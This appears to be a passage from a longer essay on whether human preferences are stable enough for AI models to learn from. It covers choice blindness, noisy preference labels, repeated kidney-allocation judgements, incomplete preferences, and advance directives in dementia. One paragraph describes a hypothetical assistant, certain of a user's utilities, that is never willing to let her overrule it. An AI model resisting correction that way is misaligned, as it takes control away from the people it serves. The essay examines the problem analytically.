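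*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which people might be expected to hold more firmly than opinions about jam. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated positions on issues then in the Swedish news. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper carrying two of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had firmly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have firmly agreed that they should be allowed to. The experimenter read the reversed position aloud to make sure the participant understood it.

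Participants immediately noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed positions on current issues, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People were more likely to notice a reversal the further their rating was from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had answered 1 or 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

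Those who did notice usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Most people reasonably trust their own handwriting, so some of the others may have believed the form over their memory. But a person with a settled view about surveillance should have found it easier to believe they had ticked the wrong box than that they held the opposite view.

### People who rate AI answers

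Developers often train AI models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, a method called preference training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on 50 people making such judgements online. Each participant compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed participants the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why.

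Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star" and chose the one that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

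| What the justification described | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake: this wasn't the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

This makes the 91% less striking. In 69 cases, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice, perhaps because they wrote from memory and hardly looked at the page. Their preference seems to have survived the swap. They clearly adopted the wrong answer in only 42 cases, about a fifth of the total. Comments such as "Good response. I like it" are weak evidence either way. Nine participants who never objected also described the swap in a final questionnaire, so some people may have noticed it and not bothered to say so.

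The participants probably didn't have strong preferences. They had nothing at stake, the texts were unfamiliar, and their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wu didn't measure how strongly they preferred one answer to the other. This is one small study by a single author, and AI models did the first sorting of the justifications, though Wu reports that all of it was checked by hand.

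### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Preference training often uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices how to score answers. If two answers' scores differ by *d*, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose 80% of people prefer answer X to answer Y. A model that has learned this perfectly will score X higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

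Now suppose that random errors reverse 30% of the labels. Only 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the labels then favour X, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, about a third of what it should be. The model still ranks X above Y, so it passes any test that checks only the ranking.

Wu found this pattern after training two fairly small reward models on about 160,000 pairs with some of the labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap in the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it in the larger one. Yet with 10% reversed, the smaller model's ranking accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Reversing the closest pairs did much more damage than reversing the clearest ones. Wu expects people to accept swaps most readily on close pairs, but tested this only on AI models acting as judges.

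Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt, and judged their picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of reversed labels rose. With half the labels reversed, they were no better than random, as expected from labels that contain no information. But the damaged model's own score for its pick still rose as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. Developers who watched only that score would therefore think the picks were improving.

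These results show why wrong labels matter, but they don't measure how common wrong labels are. Wu reversed the labels artificially. In the swap experiment, participants made their real choices before the page changed, so 91% isn't the share of labels that were wrong. It suggests only that people would be unlikely to notice if a label they gave were wrong.

### Missing a swap and having no preference

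Someone can fail to notice a swap and still have had a preference. If you ask for a window seat and the clerk prints an aisle ticket, you may not notice until you board, but you still wanted the window. Participants had no reason to check for swaps, since photographs don't normally change while someone slides them across a table. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them.

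The comparison with the ticket is imperfect, because the participants were looking at a face they hadn't chosen and describing what they liked about it. If someone chose a blonde woman, was shown a dark-haired one instead, and praised her dark hair, they can't have remembered much about why they made their choice. They may have had a slight preference that faded soon after they pointed.

A helper shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Most people who were given the photograph they hadn't chosen showed no disappointment or regret. Testing for those reactions works for Fred, who would certainly notice an empty box, but it works badly when both options are pleasant enough.

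A swap may also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that in earlier studies, within seconds, people came to like the swapped-in option more. If Tess's colleague wrongly tells her that she said curry, she may start to want curry and confirm the mistake when asked. It is better to ask her again without telling her what she said before.

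### Asking the same question ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with a much more serious question. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

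They measured response stability, which is the number of times a person gave their most common answer to a case divided by the number of times they saw that case. Suppose Ruth sees the same two patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times. Her response stability for that case is 8/10 = 80%.

Ruth answered A eight times out of ten, but a researcher who asks her only twice has a good chance of getting two different answers. Of the 45 ways to pick two of her ten answers, 28 give A both times and one gives B both times, so her answers match in 29 of the 45, or 64%. Her more common answer makes up 80% of the total. That share can't be lower than 50%, and it would average about 62% for someone who tossed a coin ten times, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

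In the cases where nearly everyone agreed, people's answers were about 99% stable. In one of these, one patient would gain twice as many years of life as the other and was at least as well placed on everything else. In the cases that divided people, stability was 86% to 90%. In one of these, one patient would gain 25 years and had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered each of the six repeated cases the same way every time.

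Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain this. In the larger study, a message showed people which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back, but they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. In one case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

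The best predictor of unstable choices was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about a patient, then added up the weights to give each patient a priority score. In the cases that divided people, participants' choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were close.

They point out that some participants may have been indifferent. If Ruth thinks two patients have equal claims, she can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing her mind. She couldn't say so in the survey, because she had to choose one of them.

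Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They departed from it least when one patient was ahead on seven of the eight facts, and more when each patient was ahead on several. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but did fewer sessions. If the people who kept coming back were more careful than most, the true figures are higher.

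### Whether the reasoning changes too

Six repeated cases can't show whether someone has started to judge patients differently in general. Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to a person's 60 choices in one session and another to the same person's choices in a later session, then had both models predict the person's choice in 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is

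(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so two models that agree on 85% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, score (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Scores fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly.

Such models disagree partly because 60 choices are too few to pin down anyone's rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating a decision-maker who always followed the same rule. With one type of model, the simulated decision-maker's sessions agreed with each other about 88% of the time, without correction for chance. Real people's sessions agreed about 80% of the time. So more than half of the apparent inconsistency would be there even if people were perfectly consistent.

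When the models came from two different people, they agreed about 74% of the time. Ruth would therefore agree with herself on another day only about six percentage points more often than with a stranger. This probably understates her consistency, because the researchers fitted the models used to compare different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more precise. Still, the difference is surprisingly small if everyone has their own settled view about who should get a kidney.

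### Noise or a change of mind

If Ruth changes her answer, she may have been tired, or she may have thought it over and decided her earlier answer was wrong. Keswani and colleagues call the second kind of change legitimate and think an AI that is supposed to share her values should follow it but ignore changes caused by fatigue or wandering attention. They ask whether the AI should go by her earlier preference, her later one, neither, or some combination.

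Response stability can't settle this, because it ignores the order of the answers.

| Ruth's ten answers, in order | Response stability | One possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A A B A A A A B A A | 80% | Two lapses of attention |
| A A A A A A A A B B | 80% | A change of mind near the end |
| A A A A A B B B B B | 50% | A change of mind halfway through |

In the last row, Ruth may have been completely sure of her answers in both weeks, yet her score is lower than coin flips would give on average. If she changed her mind, her latest answer is the one to follow. If she has a steady preference and occasionally answers by mistake, her most common answer is a better guide than her latest. If she is indifferent, both answers are equally good.

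The order of people's choices can help show which ones deserve more weight, but the same order can have opposite explanations. Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on each measure, so "stable" means only more stable than about half of the participants. Those with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their earlier choices deserve more weight. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices do. People who were unstable on both measures kept using many facts but changed how much weight they gave to each. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may have treated every case as a new problem.

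These differences affect how well an AI can learn from people. Models trained on a single participant's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, the errors mostly grew with time since the training session.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a preference changed, and recommend asking people for their reasons. This is sensible, but choice blindness makes it less promising. If people can give detailed and confident reasons for picking a face they rejected, Ruth could probably give good reasons for whichever patient she happened to choose today. There is a hint of the same problem in the kidney studies, where participants with stable answers seemed to use only a few facts but said that more of them had mattered.

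Another approach is to show Ruth both of her answers and ask which one she stands by. Unlike the participants in the swap experiments, she would then know about the conflict. The choice she endorsed on reflection would carry more weight than a single answer given on one day. But if she had no settled view before, she may be making up her mind on the spot or just giving in, as some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students may have done when an experimenter pointed out their conflicting answers.

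### Where preferences are firm

People almost always repeated their choice between kidney patients when nearly all the considerations favoured the same one. A helper can ask about such a case once and rely on the answer. When the considerations conflict, a single answer is weak evidence of what someone prefers, and Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking again on other days if the decision is important. These harder questions reveal the most about how someone trades one consideration against another, so developers can't avoid the problem by asking only easy ones.

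The participants were judging imaginary strangers and had no stake in the result. Doctors, or people deciding about their own lives, might answer more consistently. How much wavering matters also depends on who bears the consequences. If Tess can barely choose between soup and curry, she loses little when her colleague picks the wrong one. But a patient who misses out on a kidney because of the day Ruth answered could lose decades of life.

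Two patients with close priority scores can also differ. In some of the harder cases, each patient was ahead on four of the eight facts, so choosing one meant giving up quite different things from choosing the other. The scores are close because the model adds everything up on a single scale. Ruth may not have such a scale, and we can't tell from her going back and forth whether she thinks the patients' claims are equal.

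## Two careers: choices in which neither option is preferred and they are not equal

We can test whether Ruth thinks the two patients' claims are equal by making one claim slightly stronger. If she thought them equal before, even a slight advantage should decide the matter. Philosophers apply the same test to choices people make about their own lives.

Suppose Leila could become a lawyer or a professional cellist. She has spent a summer in a law firm and another touring with an orchestra, and has thought about the choice for a year. She prefers neither career to the other. *Hard Cases of Comparison* (Messerli and Reuter, 2017) discusses a similar choice between being a lawyer and being an artist, adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

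### The small-improvement argument

The law firm now offers Leila £2,000 a year more. She would rather have this job than the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to music. It follows that she never thought the two careers equally good:

1. Leila prefers neither law nor music to the other.
2. She prefers better-paid law to law.
3. She doesn't prefer better-paid law to music.
4. If she found law and music equally good, she would prefer to music anything that she prefers to law.
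5. She would then prefer better-paid law to music, which contradicts step 3. So she doesn't find law and music equally good.

Her preferences are therefore incomplete. If she were instead choosing between two law firms that she liked equally, two extra days of holiday at one of them would be enough to decide her choice.

Messerli and Reuter gave people both kinds of choice. They report that in the hard cases, a significant majority violated transitivity. By this they mean the principle that if Leila doesn't prefer better-paid law to music, and doesn't prefer music to law, then she doesn't prefer better-paid law to law. Leila violates this principle, but she doesn't violate the more familiar rule that Maria's cycle broke, because her only preference is for better-paid law over law. So calling her irrational would take a further argument.

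### Four explanations

Leila may not know her own preference. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that ignorance can't explain every such case, because people have authority over some of the answers. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie may find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but they may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. They have all the information they need about how the desserts taste to them.

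This isn't quite conclusive, because comparing a pie with the same pie plus cream is much easier than comparing something warm and sweet with something cold and sharp. A person could notice a small difference in the first comparison and miss a larger one in the second. But if someone has tasted both desserts and feels no preference, it is hard to say what would make it true that they secretly prefer the sorbet.

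Another explanation is incomparability, which is how Raz understood such cases. Neither career is better for Leila, and they aren't equal, because there is no overall comparison between them. This goes further than saying that no common unit measures both. As Chang points out, there may be no unit for measuring both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is obviously worth more. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while others distinguish them.)

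Chang's own explanation is parity. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), she argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. They are then "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her arguments uses small improvements. A music career with no pay and no audience would clearly be worse for Leila than law. That career could be improved a little at a time, adding one concert a year at each step, until it became the one she is actually considering. It is hard to believe that a single extra concert could make two comparable careers incomparable, so they must still be comparable at the end.

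Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similarly, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap.

Messerli and Reuter tried to test incomparability directly. They reasoned that if two careers are strictly incomparable, anyone who finally accepts the law job after being offered enough extra holiday must be accepting it for the holiday, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer extra days. They report evidence that people don't treat the options in some hard cases as incomparable. But the test seems weak, because we would expect the same pattern even if the careers were roughly comparable. Each extra day does more to make up for losing music if someone values holidays highly.

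The last explanation is vagueness. "Prefers" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and Leila's choice may be one of them. Nicolas Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), contends that the argument can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability. Chang replies with what she calls the problem of "resolutional remainder": if the matter were merely vague, Leila could settle it arbitrarily and nothing difficult would remain. But the choice may feel difficult simply because Leila will lose something she loves whichever career she chooses, which is true on all four explanations.

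| Explanation | Leila's situation | Would full information settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She prefers one career but doesn't know which | Yes |
| Incomparability | The two careers have no overall ranking | No |
| Parity | The careers are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal | No |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate whether she prefers one | Usually not |

The exception in the last row is for philosophers who think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. If they are right, vagueness is a kind of ignorance too. Learning more might also change Leila until she had a preference, but, as with Vera, which option she preferred could depend on what she learned last.

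A helper mostly needs to know whether Leila is ignorant of her own preference. On the other three explanations, she has no preference between the careers for the helper to discover.

### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function can't represent Leila's preferences, because it would score one career higher or score them equally. A set of functions can, if she prefers A to B only if every function scores A higher, and finds them equally good only if every function gives them the same score.

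Suppose one function emphasises security and the other self-expression:

| | Law | Law with £2,000 more | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 8 | 8.2 | 6 |
| Self-expression | 4 | 4.1 | 7 |

Both functions rank law with the raise above law without it, so Leila prefers law with the raise. But they rank law and music differently, with or without the raise, so she has no preference between those two careers.

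A large enough raise would change that. If every £2,000 adds 0.2 to the first score and 0.1 to the second, the second function puts law ahead of music once the raise exceeds £60,000. A helper could then accept the law job for her without deciding which function is right.

Giving each career a range of values instead wouldn't work. If law ran from 4 to 8 and better-paid law from 4.1 to 8.2, the ranges would overlap almost completely, so they wouldn't show that Leila definitely prefers the better-paid job. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves mathematically that such ranges can't represent parity.

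*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) proposes building an AI on the same principle, with several reward models that each weigh the person's aims slightly differently. The AI would treat a choice as hard whenever the models ranked the options differently. Wang takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the different rankings to jurors in one person's head. Unlike Vera's parliament, this jury has to be unanimous, so it doesn't matter how many members hold each view. But someone still has to decide which rankings to include, and each added ranking can only remove preferences.

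Even with an agreed set of functions, a helper needs a rule for choosing when they conflict. Suppose Leila could also teach the cello, which scores 7 for security and 5 for self-expression. She doesn't prefer law or music to teaching, because each scores lower than teaching on one function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes one rule that would allow teaching for this reason, and another that would exclude it because neither function ranks it first. Leila's preferences don't determine which rule to use.

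### Whether incomplete preferences lead to losses

Some decision theorists argue that Leila's preferences are irrational because they could cost her money. Suppose she has the better-paid law job, and someone offers to swap it for a place in an orchestra. She has no preference, so she may accept. They then offer to swap the orchestra place for the law job at its original, lower salary. She again has no preference, so she may accept that too. She now has a job she likes less than the one she started with, and earns £2,000 a year less.

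This couldn't happen if her preferences were complete and transitive. To accept both swaps, she would have to like music at least as much as better-paid law, and law at least as much as music. She would then like law at least as much as better-paid law, which she doesn't.

This argument is weaker than the one against Maria's cycle. Maria's preferences required her to make every swap, but Leila can decline a swap without going against hers. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she has given up and never accepting an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. Once she has given up the better-paid law job, she refuses the original one.

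Critics can object that a rational person should consider only what lies ahead, whereas this rule requires Leila to refuse the law job but would let someone with the same preferences who had started in the orchestra accept it. This objection seems weak. Leila has a good reason to consider her past choices, since doing so protects her from a loss by her own standards.

The rule does make her choices harder for an observer to interpret. She exchanges better-paid law for music, then refuses to exchange music for law. Someone who ranked music first, better-paid law second and law last would behave the same way. A helper who took over after the first swap would also need to know that she had turned down better-paid law.

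### Committing to a career

Chang thinks people in Leila's position can do something better than toss a coin. Leila can commit herself to music, and so give herself a new reason to be a musician. Wang disagrees with Chang on many other points, but agrees that people can form a preference without learning anything new.

Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his mother. If he thinks it over and resolves to fight, he becomes someone for whom fighting comes first. He could also join because of a coin toss, but then he wouldn't have settled anything about himself. Wang accepts that a coin is fine for smaller choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but says Chang would see something wrong with tossing a coin even then.

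The difference may show only later. If Leila has merely picked music, she should be as open as before to an offer from the law firm, but if she has committed herself to music, she will turn down the law job even with the extra £2,000.

Leila had no stronger reason to commit herself to music than to law, so as far as her earlier reasons go, committing is as arbitrary as tossing a coin. But once she has committed herself, she has a settled aim that can organise the rest of her life, much like the policies that Bratman describes.

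On this view, Leila's volition doesn't exist until she commits herself, so a helper can't find it beforehand, though the helper might be able to predict it. If Leila would commit herself to music whatever happened to her this year, then something about her already favours music, and the helper seems to have discovered what she wants. But suppose she would choose music after dinner with a cellist friend and law after dinner with her aunt, a judge. A helper who knows that she is seeing the friend tonight can predict her choice correctly, but the prediction depends as much on her plans for the evening as on anything about her.

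Until she decides, the helper can still turn down the original law job when the better-paid one is available, find out more about both careers, and ask the orchestra for more time.

### When people have to give an answer

Preference training usually can't record a judgment like Leila's, because people have to pick one of the two options. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested the effect of forcing a choice by asking people which patient should get a kidney in 15 imaginary cases. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also choose to "flip a coin". In each case, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient.

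| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 people who could choose a coin flip | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| 60 people who had to choose a patient | 751 | 149 | – |

When people could choose to flip a coin, they did so in 30% of their answers. The majority patients get 89% of the votes if we ignore those answers, and 77% if we split them evenly between the patients. In the group that had to choose a patient, they got 83%, a statistically significant difference from both figures. So neither of these simple methods lets us work out what people would say with a coin available from what they say without one.

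If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips must have gone to the majority patient when people had to choose. This suggests that many people who choose the coin lean slightly towards one patient. In another case, the patients differed only in that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the one who drank less, but most of those who were offered the coin chose it.

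These two patients aren't incomparable, since they differ in only one small way. People may think that one drink a week shouldn't decide who gets a kidney. So if Ruth still can't choose in the small-improvement test after one patient's claim gets slightly stronger, she may just think the improvement shouldn't count. To check step 2 of the argument, we also have to ask whether she would choose the improved patient over an otherwise identical one. A coin flip is a similarly awkward measure of indecision, because someone may choose it as the fairest way to decide and not because they have no preference.

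A second, larger study compared several explanations of why people choose the coin. The best explanation for some people was that the patients seemed too similar, and for others it was that both patients had strong claims. The study also tested a model in which people can't decide unless one patient is clearly ahead on every fact. This model was not the best for any of the 106 people in the group that had the coin option, so people seem willing to trade some facts off against others.

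Forcing an answer can also make a reasonable person look careless. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that someone with two utility functions makes each forced choice using a weighted average of them, with weights that vary a little each time. With Leila's scores, law beats music whenever security gets more than 60% of the weight. If that weight varies between 55% and 65%, she will choose law on some days and music on others. But she will never choose law over better-paid law, because both functions rank better-paid law higher.

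An AI assistant that assumes she has only one utility function will treat her changing answers as mistakes. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, if the assistant is also certain what her utilities are, letting her overrule it is never its best option, because it expects her to do so in error. The problem disappears if she can say that she finds two options incomparable and the assistant represents both of her utility functions. The result applies to an idealised assistant that has no doubt about her utilities, but it shows how an AI could become less willing to accept correction when people have no way to report that options are incomparable.

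Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, found another advantage of letting people report indecision. In their simulations, a program that could use such reports needed considerably fewer questions to learn a person's preferences accurately. They also point out that questions about single cases can't capture some wants. If Ruth wants kidneys to go to men and women in fair proportion, her answer about one pair of patients should depend on who gets the other kidneys, but the question doesn't include that information.

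Wang doubts that an extra button would be enough. If Leila picks law, her choice alone doesn't show whether she prefers it, picked at random, or made up her mind while answering. A button marked "incomparable" would help only if people could distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and Wang thinks most people would need careful instruction to do so. The small-improvement test might avoid part of this problem, since Leila can say whether £2,000 would settle the matter without having heard the word "incomparable".

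Developers also cannot easily use AI models in place of people here. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given the option of flipping a coin between patients chose it much less often than people did.

Chang has proposed that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide. Wang replies that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which may face many such choices in a single journey, with no time to ask. That objection doesn't apply to Leila's choice between careers, because she has months to decide and an assistant can wait for her decision without doing any harm.

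## Infants, dementia and life-changing choices: whose wants count

A helper who can't tell which career Leila wants can wait for her to decide, but nobody can wait for a six-month-old baby to decide whether to grow up, or for a woman with Alzheimer's disease to recover and say whether she wants treatment. People's wants at one stage of life may also conflict with their wants at another, and the helper then has to know which wants count.

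### What a baby wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky asks why an AI shouldn't extrapolate each person separately and give everyone their own wish. This proposal is close to his position in 2001, but by 2004 he thought it would be a dangerous way to start, partly because of infants.

A six-month-old doesn't know that it is supposed to become an adult. Yudkowsky argues that this plan exists in its genes and its parents' minds, but not in its own psychology. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's volition might find no wish to grow up. It might make the baby vastly more capable without making it any more like an adult, a result Yudkowsky calls a super-infant. He also worried that the volitions of people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might not include what most of us would call being rescued.

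He wasn't certain that super-infants would be a bad thing. People in the thirty-second century might ask what right we had to judge them. Or they might require every mind to reach some minimum level before deciding what to become next, as a six-year-old would first have to grow into an 18-year-old. But an AI built on individual volitions would settle the question in advance, since it could consider the parents' wishes only if the baby's extrapolated volition included some reason to. The choice would also be permanent, because no individual's volition could rewrite the rules for everyone. An AI that started from humankind as a whole could still hand decisions over to individuals later.

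This is a good reason not to start with individual volitions, but it leaves open whether the baby has a volition about growing up at all. The baby wants milk and company, even though it is one of Frankfurt's wantons. But to find out what it would want if it knew about adulthood, we would have to give it language and many concepts. If we did this as parents do, the child would probably want to grow up. If we did it only to serve the baby's present wants, we might get a super-infant who finds adults pitiful. Both would approve of how we had treated them, and nothing about the baby favours either result. It seems better to say that the baby has no volition on the matter than that it has a muddled one, because it isn't torn between two wishes.

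Doctors and courts face a practical version of this problem. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two standards for deciding on a patient's behalf: substituted judgement, which means working out what the patient would have chosen, and best interests, which means doing what is good for them. Infants lack even the starting points of a decision, so a surrogate has no point of view to reconstruct and can only apply the best-interests standard. But if an older child who can't understand a complicated medical choice loves dancing, and one of the treatments might stop her from dancing, a surrogate can take that into account. So people can have something like a volition about their treatment years before they can choose it themselves.

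### Margo

In 1991, Andrew Firlik described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he had met as a medical student. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order, and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also asked readers to suppose that Margo had signed an advance directive, which gives written instructions for doctors to follow when a patient can no longer make decisions. In it, she refused lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

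### Dworkin: the earlier decision

Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the directive. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) had already set out much of the argument, asking why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. A common answer, that people usually know their own interests best, is incomplete, because we also let people smoke when they admit that smoking is bad for them, and let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it. If it were the whole reason, the directive would carry little weight, because Margo signed it before she had any experience of living with dementia.

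Dworkin concluded that autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost that ability, so the decisions they made before then remain in force. He called this precedent autonomy and tested it with a hypothetical case. A Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, has signed a document refusing them, but begs for one after an accident.

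| Who asks to be saved | Able to run his or her own life? | Appalled later? | Dworkin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Witness who loses his nerve | Yes | Yes | Treat him |
| A Witness whom the accident has temporarily deranged | No | Yes | Don't treat him |
| A patient with permanent dementia | No | No | Don't treat him |

Both Witnesses will be appalled if the doctors save them, so only the difference in capacity can explain why we should treat one and not the other. Dworkin infers that a request from someone without capacity can't cancel an earlier decision. That doesn't quite follow for Margo, the patient in the last row. It may be right to refuse the deranged Witness's request because he both lacks capacity and would recover, if treated, to find that the doctors had ignored his faith. Margo will never recover, so she won't be appalled if the doctors ignore her earlier decision.

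Dworkin admitted that his argument has "austere consequences". It implies that a patient's right to autonomy requires doctors to let him die even if he pleads for his life, though Dworkin allowed that they might have other good reasons to save him.

In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added that letting Margo die would also be good for her. He thought people have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain or boredom, and critical interests in having what they value come about, whether or not they are there to enjoy it. For example, we can preserve a wooden boat for the sake of a dead sailor who loved it. Similarly, Dworkin thought Margo still has a critical interest in avoiding a life she considered undignified, although she can no longer understand that interest. He thought it matters more than her pleasure in painting.

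On this view, Margo's volition is what she decided about her life as a whole when she was last able to judge it. Dworkin insisted that it must be an actual decision. A family's guess about what a patient would have chosen may be evidence of his interests, but following it doesn't respect his autonomy. A patient who never made such a decision therefore has no precedent autonomy to respect. Yudkowsky's definition, by contrast, doesn't require an actual decision.

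That difference could decide whether Margo lives, but we can't tell from her signature alone why she signed. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, then like Fred she made a mistake, and with true beliefs she might not have signed. But if she thought that living without her memory was degrading however pleasant it was, learning how happy she would be might not have changed her mind.

### Dresser: the patient in front of the doctor

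Dresser (1995) argued in *Dworkin on Dementia* that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her reasons was that Margo didn't know what her life with dementia would be like. Dale replies in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* that people often make decisions without knowing the outcome, and that Margo might have put her critical interests first anyway. This is a good reply if Margo thought dementia degrading, but not if she was simply wrong about how it would feel. A directive that gave her reasons would help her doctors more than one that gave only instructions.

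Dresser had also argued in 1986 that a surrogate can affect only the present and future, so serving interests the patient no longer has is pointless. Dworkin uses the sailor's boat to answer that we can still do what someone wanted after they have stopped wanting it. But the sailor has no present interest in sinking the boat, whereas Margo has present interests that conflict with her earlier wish.

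Her most radical argument was that severe dementia may change someone's psychology so much that a new person replaces the old one. If so, the directive is an instruction to let somebody else die. Dworkin believed that people survive even the most serious dementia, but conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if he was wrong. Dale points out that children also change enormously, but we don't conclude that a new person has replaced the baby.

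Some philosophers would follow the directive even if Margo is a new individual. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested that the old Margo would have "something like a property right" over a successor who is not a person, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. But unlike a corpse, the new Margo is conscious and enjoys painting, and Jaworska's encyclopedia entry rightly calls the extension to conscious beings controversial. Jeff McMahan thinks that the old and new Margo could be the same individual and still have little reason to care about each other as people normally care about their own past and future. He nevertheless gives priority to the earlier Margo, partly because she had the longer and more substantial part of the life.

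Dresser's position is more a reason not to depend on a theory of Margo's volition than a rival theory of it. Margo can enjoy her days without having any wish about how long they should continue, and her doctors can protect that enjoyment as they would protect a baby's. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) added that our duties to people with disabilities support limits on what directives can control.

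### Jaworska: what a patient still values

In contrast, Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argued that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still form critical interests. They may be unable to organise their lives because they forget what they were doing, but still care about their families or believe that they should help other people. According to Carter, Jaworska gives three signs that people value something rather than merely desire it: they think they are right to value it, their self-worth is tied to it, and it matters to them apart from any experience they will get from it.

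A woman might refuse treatment because she values her independence above everything. Later, she might no longer care about independence, but love her family and want to be with them. On Jaworska's view, her surrogate should then act on what she values now and do the reasoning she can't. If she wants to visit her sister but can't work out which bus to take, she needs the same sort of help as Fred did with his boxes. Her volition then combines her present values with somebody else's knowledge.

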